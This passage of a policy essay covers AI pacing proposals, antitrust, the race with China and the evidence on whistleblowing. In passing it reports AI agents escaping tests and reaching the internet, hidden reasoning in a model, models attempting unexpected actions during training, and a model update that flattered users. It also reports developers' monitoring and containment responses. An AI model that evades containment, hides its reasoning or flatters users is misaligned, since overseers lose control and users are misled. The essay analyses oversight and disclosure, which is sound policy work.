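3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access immediately, whatever its competitors did. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also give evaluators such access. Elon Musk wrote only, "Dario is right." According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body.

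None of the four gave a date, a speed or a limit. The commitment to evaluators is useful, but evaluators do not slow anything down by being in the building. Anthropic has since gone further. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

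TheWrap also reports that critics say such rules would protect Anthropic's position and make it harder for smaller companies to compete. A leading company would certainly benefit from rules that preserved its lead. But Amodei's proposal would bind the frontier developers, and it would be odd to make a small company host permanent evaluators for a model that is far from dangerous. Critics have a better case against the vague "common safety standards" in his second step, because the largest companies would probably write them.

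### A common limit on capability

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements.

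Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure is better. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. If that probability improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity is convenient for an agreement because it is a single number that companies can track over many years.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Republic World reports that Amodei called the same day for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

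Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He released Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on this. But he thought perplexity was easy to manipulate and left out much of what makes a model capable, and he warned that a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

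Kaplan's warning is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without much change in how well it predicts ordinary text. A company could stop just short of the perplexity limit and keep making its agents more capable. OpenAI would presumably answer that perplexity should be used with other evaluations, but that would lose the simplicity of a single number.

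Pachocki's proposal did not specify the milestone or who would check it. The evaluators in Anthropic's plan, who would have employee-like access, might be able to check whether a company had crossed OpenAI's proposed limit, so the two proposals could work well together.

Publishing perplexity figures also reveals capability, and information about capability raises the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If Google learned from OpenAI's figures that it was only slightly behind, it might cut its testing to catch up. Under an agreement with real checks, the same figures would let competitors see that nobody was cheating. Publishing them for long without such an agreement therefore seems risky.

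### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agreed to delay better engines, for example, their customers would have clear reason to complain. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that an agreement to pause AI development could look like a similar restraint, according to people who spoke to journalists for a report published in The Irish Times.

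On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying users across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies formed an illegal agreement when the executives endorsed Amodei's plan, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

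The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but they call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility with collective restraint. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they accept the companies' right to ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The companies' good intentions may not protect them from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors justify restricting competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

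The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported a plan that set no speed, and companies may hold similar opinions without making a deal. Altman's only definite promise that day was to admit evaluators, which does not reduce what any subscriber gets. On these facts the lawsuit looks weak. If the companies later adopted a common perplexity limit and delayed models because of it, a similar lawsuit would be much stronger. No court ruling in the case is publicly known.

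Amodei had expected the problem and asked the government to arrange the companies' safety talks, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI welcomed federal rules but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both men may be right. Companies can probably exchange safety methods and invite evaluators under existing law, but they would take a much larger risk by agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

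A legislature could remove the antitrust obstacle by setting the limit itself. Companies would then have to slow down without needing an agreement, and the limit would also bind a competitor that had refused to join one. Until then, antitrust law leaves each developer free to slow down on its own, but doing so alone puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

### The argument about China

Even an agreement among all American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors. Many people in Washington think the United States should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this position and argues against it. A country that races to AGI avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow down other countries' developers.

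People in the industry have energetically promoted the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, telling the president that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen argued against AI safety regulation by citing the danger of Chinese domination. Both men had money at stake, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

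Anthropic takes a more moderate view, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules, and that they have a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was "several years behind" in producing advanced chips in large numbers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports limits on chip exports, so it has an interest in how people see this lead.

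The American lead is much shorter in finished models than in chips. The research group Epoch AI found that between 2023 and 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Chinese developers can do a lot with fewer chips, and they can learn from American models already on the market. People on each side of the debate tend to choose the measure of the lead that suits them.

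### What safety would cost in the race

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the main safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If they wasted 2% of America's computing power, the advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.8 times.

In a discussion on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the essayist explains part of the estimate. Safety testing itself might add 0.1% to the cost of training a model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% for everything combined. A critic objected that extra coordination slows a company's work in ways that a budget does not show, and the essayist replied that his figure already included this.

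The estimate is persuasive for tests and reports but not for longer pauses, because a tenfold advantage in computing power does not make up for lost time. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. One such delay is tolerable, but four or five would use up almost the whole lead.

However, Chinese developers might also slow down if American developers paused. The newsletter *America First* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that slower progress in American models would probably slow open models elsewhere, since their developers draw on American work. If this is right, American developers could pause for longer than the simple calculation implies and still keep part of their lead.

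Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company in China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Chinese regulators can therefore delay a chatbot's release, which American regulators generally cannot do.

China's assessments concentrate on content, including banned political content, and on discrimination and personal data. The measures do not apply to research or to models that a company uses only internally. A government framework from September 2025 covers the risk of people losing control of AI, but it is not binding on companies. The Chinese rules therefore place a real burden on developers but do much less than California's or the EU's to reveal catastrophic risks.

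### How secrecy limits what insiders may say

A government that treats AI as a matter of national security also has more reason to classify information about it. Suppose the engineer's safety team wanted a month because some of its biological weapons tests used classified material from a government laboratory. To work on those tests, she would have needed a security clearance and a signed agreement with the government. If she then told a journalist what the missing tests were for, she could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

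She could still take her concern to the intelligence committees in Congress or to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside a government agency. Her state's attorney general would normally have no staff cleared to read the details. The federal immunity for people who report trade secrets does not cover classified information. A state whistleblower law might protect her job if she reported only that the company had shortened the tests, but without the classified details, an official might not understand why the change mattered.

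Nobody outside government and the companies knows how much frontier testing is classified. Some secrecy is clearly justified, because a report on how well a model designs a pathogen could help someone make one. But officials could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing decision. Governments could limit this by classifying the methods and detailed results while keeping basic facts public, such as how long the tests lasted and whether the model passed.

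A Chinese engineer has far fewer options for disclosing safety problems than an American one. China revised its state secrets law in 2024 and extended controls to "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. An engineer may be unable to tell whether a failed safety test counts as a work secret. Outsiders therefore hear about American failures much more often than Chinese ones, which can make American developers look more reckless and leaves American officials guessing how careful Chinese developers are.

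### Why a country might slow down anyway

Supporters of a pause usually want one that includes China. Astral Codex Ten quotes Pause AI, one of the most demanding campaign groups, asking for an enforced international treaty and arguing that China would want one if other countries had to stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that countries could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, because a country gains little from winning if the technology then escapes its control.

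The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to both sides. A larger lead allows the leader to be safer. At an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the probability of disaster from 70% to 40%, provided the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. Anthropic makes roughly this argument for keeping advanced chips from China.

But a government may increase enmity by trying to hold its rival back. Suppose export controls raised America's lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the world would be in more danger even though America was further ahead. There are signs that something like this could happen. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion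 of Control* argues that the rivalry has already delayed work on an international safety framework.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers a competitor that may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever its rival does. If each side thinks the other is likely enough to be crazy, both race until disaster. If they trust each other moderately, they may either stop at once or never stop. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

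Amodei's embedded evaluators would be harder to arrange between governments, since neither country would readily let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. The two governments could start with something less intrusive, such as telling each other promptly when agents escape from a test, which wouldn't require either to reveal how its models work.

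## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

A disclosure about AI is worthwhile only if it leads someone to act differently. The company may correct the fault that was disclosed. Fear of exposure may deter that company or its competitors from similar faults later. A legislature or regulator may also change the rules for every developer.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the engineer's safety team got a week of testing instead of a month. The company would correct the fault by giving the model the missing three weeks. If the company gave its next model a full month without anyone complaining, or if a competitor lengthened its own tests after reading the article, that would suggest deterrence. A law requiring every developer to test for a month would change the rules.

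Correction of a disclosed problem is the easiest effect to observe, because an outsider can often repeat the test that revealed it. Deterrence is harder to show because conduct might have improved anyway, so a researcher has to compare the exposed company with similar ones that were not exposed. Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, distinguishes "specific deterrence" of the company in the news from "general deterrence" of companies that want to avoid such coverage. New rules are public, but a researcher still has to determine whether lawmakers would have passed them without the disclosure. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of these effects, because a company that becomes more open may report more incidents while causing fewer.

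### Companies tend to fix what outsiders can measure

Companies respond to AI failures with public statements far more often than with visible repairs. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incidents in a public database. Those responsible made public statements in 51% of them, but only 10.6% led to a change in the system's design and 7.5% to a change in a law or an organisation's policy. The database relies mainly on public sources such as news articles, so it probably misses some repairs that were not publicised. The rates for rare outcomes are also rough, because the language model used to classify outcomes correctly classified only 87% of the actions in a sample that people had checked.

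Research on face-analysis software offers clearer evidence of companies correcting their products after disclosure. In the Gender Shades study, researchers measured how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged people's gender, and named the companies when they published the results. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

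Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had much higher error rates, up to 31% on darker-skinned women. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the comparison doesn't prove that the first audit caused the improvement. Five companies are too few to rule out coincidence, but publicity seems the most likely explanation.

The correction was also narrow. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) retested Microsoft's and Amazon's products in October 2019, after both companies had been through a public audit of gender classification. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was half a percentage point or less on that task, but about 29 points when the same products guessed people's ages. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, had a 19-point gap on gender.

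Frontier developers may respond to evaluators in the same way. If an evaluator published how often a model refused one kind of dangerous biology request, the developer would probably raise that rate, but someone would still have to test related kinds of request.

### Whistleblowing in other industries

The closest evidence on deterrence comes from accounting. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017), Wilde compared companies whose employees made whistleblowing allegations with companies that faced none. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly at the accused companies relative to the others, and the effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde explains that after a complaint, managers know regulators may look at them more closely.

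Wilde found his 317 companies through retaliation complaints filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, between 2003 and 2010. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that this sample leaves out whistleblowers who filed no such complaint, so it mostly misses companies that treated their whistleblowers well. Employees may also complain when misconduct is at its worst, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway. The comparison companies reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

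Organisations often have another whistleblowing case after the first. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. In at least 67% of the cases, the organisation had already had a whistleblowing case, and in at least 53% it had another one later. This is compatible with Wilde's result, because the typical organisation had about 38,000 employees and could easily have a second scandal even if it had become more careful. The sample also included only famous, successful disclosures.

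The evidence for general deterrence is better. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that had violated safety rules, but only when a case passed a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from other influences. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers.

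Leaks can deter too. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) covers leaks of customer information from banks in tax havens. After the first leak, depositors suddenly moved money out of the havens, and the market value of banks known to help tax evaders fell sharply. Banks with no known connection to tax evasion did not lose value. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects, perhaps because the most nervous customers had already left.

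The possibility of a report may be enough to change how a company behaves. Heemin Lee of Baruch College found that exposure to state laws rewarding whistleblowers lowered a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* The effect is modest, since it would turn a 10% chance of fraud into 9.3%. Executives have good reason to take reports seriously. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that penalties were higher and prison sentences longer when a whistleblower was involved.

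Reports that never become public may help as well. AIWI's case for openness draws on Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which linked more internal reports with fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gave figures from an earlier draft that covered more than 900 company systems. A company that used its system fairly heavily (one standard deviation more than average) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

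These findings are only associations. In the final study, 54.9% of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8.1% were about workplace safety, so the results are mostly about problems that managers already understand and courts already punish.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, have stronger evidence of cause and effect, but on a different question. They studied more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue over fraud against the US government and keep part of the money recovered. Three appeals-court decisions raised the possible rewards in some parts of the country at different times, so the economists could compare affected courts with unaffected ones.

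Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where rewards had risen. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. Higher rewards therefore seem to bring out useful information. The study does not measure whether the accused companies behaved better afterwards, but whistleblowers reported that companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and usually ignored the problem.

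### What carries over to AI

An AI executive who learns of a complaint can also expect regulators to look more closely, so Wilde's explanation should apply whenever the complaint concerns a breach of law. Johnson's explanation may apply even more strongly, because a developer could lose valuable staff to competitors over a publicised failure even if it had broken no rule.

Accounting fraud is illegal, though, and regulators can check a company's books years later. The engineer's company may have broken no law by testing for only a week, so it has less to fear from an investigation. Any harm could also appear long after the release, by which time the executives who shortened the tests may have sold their shares and left.

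The effect of disclosure is very hard to measure when the harms are rare. Wilde studied 317 accused companies, but there are only about five leading American frontier developers. If each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and disclosure cut this to 1%, the chance that none of them caused one in five years would rise from 60% to 78%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that disclosure had worked. Researchers would learn more from frequent events, such as agents escaping from tests, and from how long developers spend on testing.

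### What followed the main AI disclosures

The table covers changes within six months of each disclosure, or by early December 2026 for the most recent ones.

| What came out | What changed | What else could explain it | Is the change binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI gave up its threat to vested equity and dropped most non-disparagement terms | OpenAI says it had noticed the equity provision a month earlier | Partly, since former staff could rely on a written release but OpenAI writes its future contracts |
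| The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC, June and July 2024 | OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October | Questions from senators, and an SEC rule that already applied | The SEC rule is, the company's policy mostly is not |
| Senate testimony about weak security at OpenAI, September 2024 | No new federal law | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| The Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and rebuilt its isolation and monitoring | Worrying behaviour in unreleased models, and the need to fix an obvious security fault | No |
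| Jacob Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' warnings, September 2026 | Developers promised evaluators more access and signed the White House Accord | The Hugging Face attack and the July letter | No |
| Gaps that outside testers found in OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Wider monitoring of training runs | Work that OpenAI had begun after July | No |
| OpenAI's admissions about its agents, July to November 2026 | California sued | The state's own investigation | Only if a court makes an order |

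GPT-6.1 Astra is not in the table because OpenAI shelved it after its own tests, before the public knew about the problem.

The exit agreements are the clearest example of a correction after disclosure, since OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity the day after Kelsey Piper's article. Sam Altman said in August 2024 that the company had removed the clauses so that staff would feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. A contract term is also unusually easy to correct, because changing it delays no product and any employee can check the new wording.

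Publicity probably explains less of what OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, since it would have had to fix such a serious security fault anyway. thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that Altman attributed the slowdown in training to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came eight days after the break-in, while the alert about the agent that reached the internet in September took 15 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures for two different incidents, but they suggest a real improvement.

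In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations.

Developers can scale back voluntary changes once public attention fades. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI signed with four of them in November give them less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research may speak to, and that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The company linked the agreements to the White House Accord,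 as ITPro reports, and did not mention Altman's promise.

The agreements are still useful. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right.

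There is much less evidence of deterrence. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an online essay, counts at least three separate public failures in how OpenAI trained its models to behave. The first was a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. That embarrassment did not prevent different failures later. The essay acknowledges that it was written in an afternoon, and nobody can count the failures that OpenAI avoided for fear of more bad publicity. But no AI study comparable to Wilde's or Johnson's has shown a deterrent effect at frontier developers.

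Changes in the rules can take longer than six months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to guide the state's policy, mentions the Right to Warn letter in its discussion of whistleblower protection. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost 19 months after the letter. California had already considered a broader AI bill in 2024, so the letter was at most one influence. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers staff even at developers whose employees never signed such a letter, and a company cannot withdraw it when public attention fades.

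### The harms of disclosure

Even a false allegation can cost a company money. Lee and Qin, two accounting researchers at the University of Melbourne, found that companies facing whistleblowing allegations paid higher audit fees whether or not the allegations had substance. *Whistle-Blowing*, a study of employees' public allegations of financial misconduct, reports that the company's share price fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over five days. For a listed company worth $850 billion, a fall of that size would be about $24 billion. Some of the fall is a reasonable response to true allegations, so the average overstates the harm from false ones.

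Rewards could in theory encourage baseless claims. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos raised this concern in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019) because they found that only 30% of False Claims Act lawsuits ended in a settlement. Their later finding that higher rewards slightly increased the share of settlements is good evidence against it. These lawsuits also start under seal, so the Justice Department can investigate before the accused company or the public hears about them. An employee of an AI developer who first reports to an attorney general gets a similar check on her facts, which she would not get by posting on social media.

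Disclosure can also expose secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that disclosing details of a company's security and monitoring could create security problems, but concludes that companies can manage most of the risks of disclosure with existing practices. None of the disclosures in the table is known to have helped an attacker. The September article about Astra's hidden reasoning may have helped competitors a little by revealing that such a technique worked. The bank leaks involved private customer information, and an AI employee who leaked users' conversations to prove a point could seriously harm innocent people.

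Managers who fear leaks may invite fewer people to sensitive discussions. Evidence of this is scarce, partly because employees may never hear about the meetings they missed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says in a statement that many of its researchers work productively with outside groups (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

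Neither side has shown whether safety staff now see less than they did before October. A company that shuts out its safety staff makes its own mistakes harder to catch. In Stubben and Welch's earlier draft, companies with heavily used internal reporting systems did not have more reports to regulators, which may give managers some reassurance. A developer could commit in writing to having its safety team present for every release decision, and evaluators could check the attendance records.

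Executives may put less in writing if they expect a court or a journalist to read it. OpenAI's president has had to read his diary to a jury. Stubben and Welch write that managers may see a reporting system as "a digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed". They also found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after Congress created rewards for outside whistleblowers in 2010. Some employees may have gone to the government instead, although Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who first reported internally.

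Record-keeping rules, like the one in SB 53, are a partial answer. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers keep tamper-proof records of their agents' actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such records would preserve evidence of an agent's break-in but not of a conversation in which an executive decided to shorten the tests. Companies do have their own reasons to write such decisions down, since hundreds of engineers need written instructions to carry them out.

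Finally, a developer may lose the people who worry most about safety. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in late September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic. He can no longer object to a release from inside the company. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57% to 67% of their cases, so some whistleblowers have little choice about leaving. Dey and colleagues traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers and found that 52% moved to a job at least as good, but 42% eventually worked in a different industry. AI safety has few experienced specialists, so the field would suffer if whistleblowers left it at a similar rate.

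Employees often speak out because they have already decided to leave. If a company makes public criticism harder, they may still leave, but quietly. The company could do more to keep them by acting on their concerns while they still work there.
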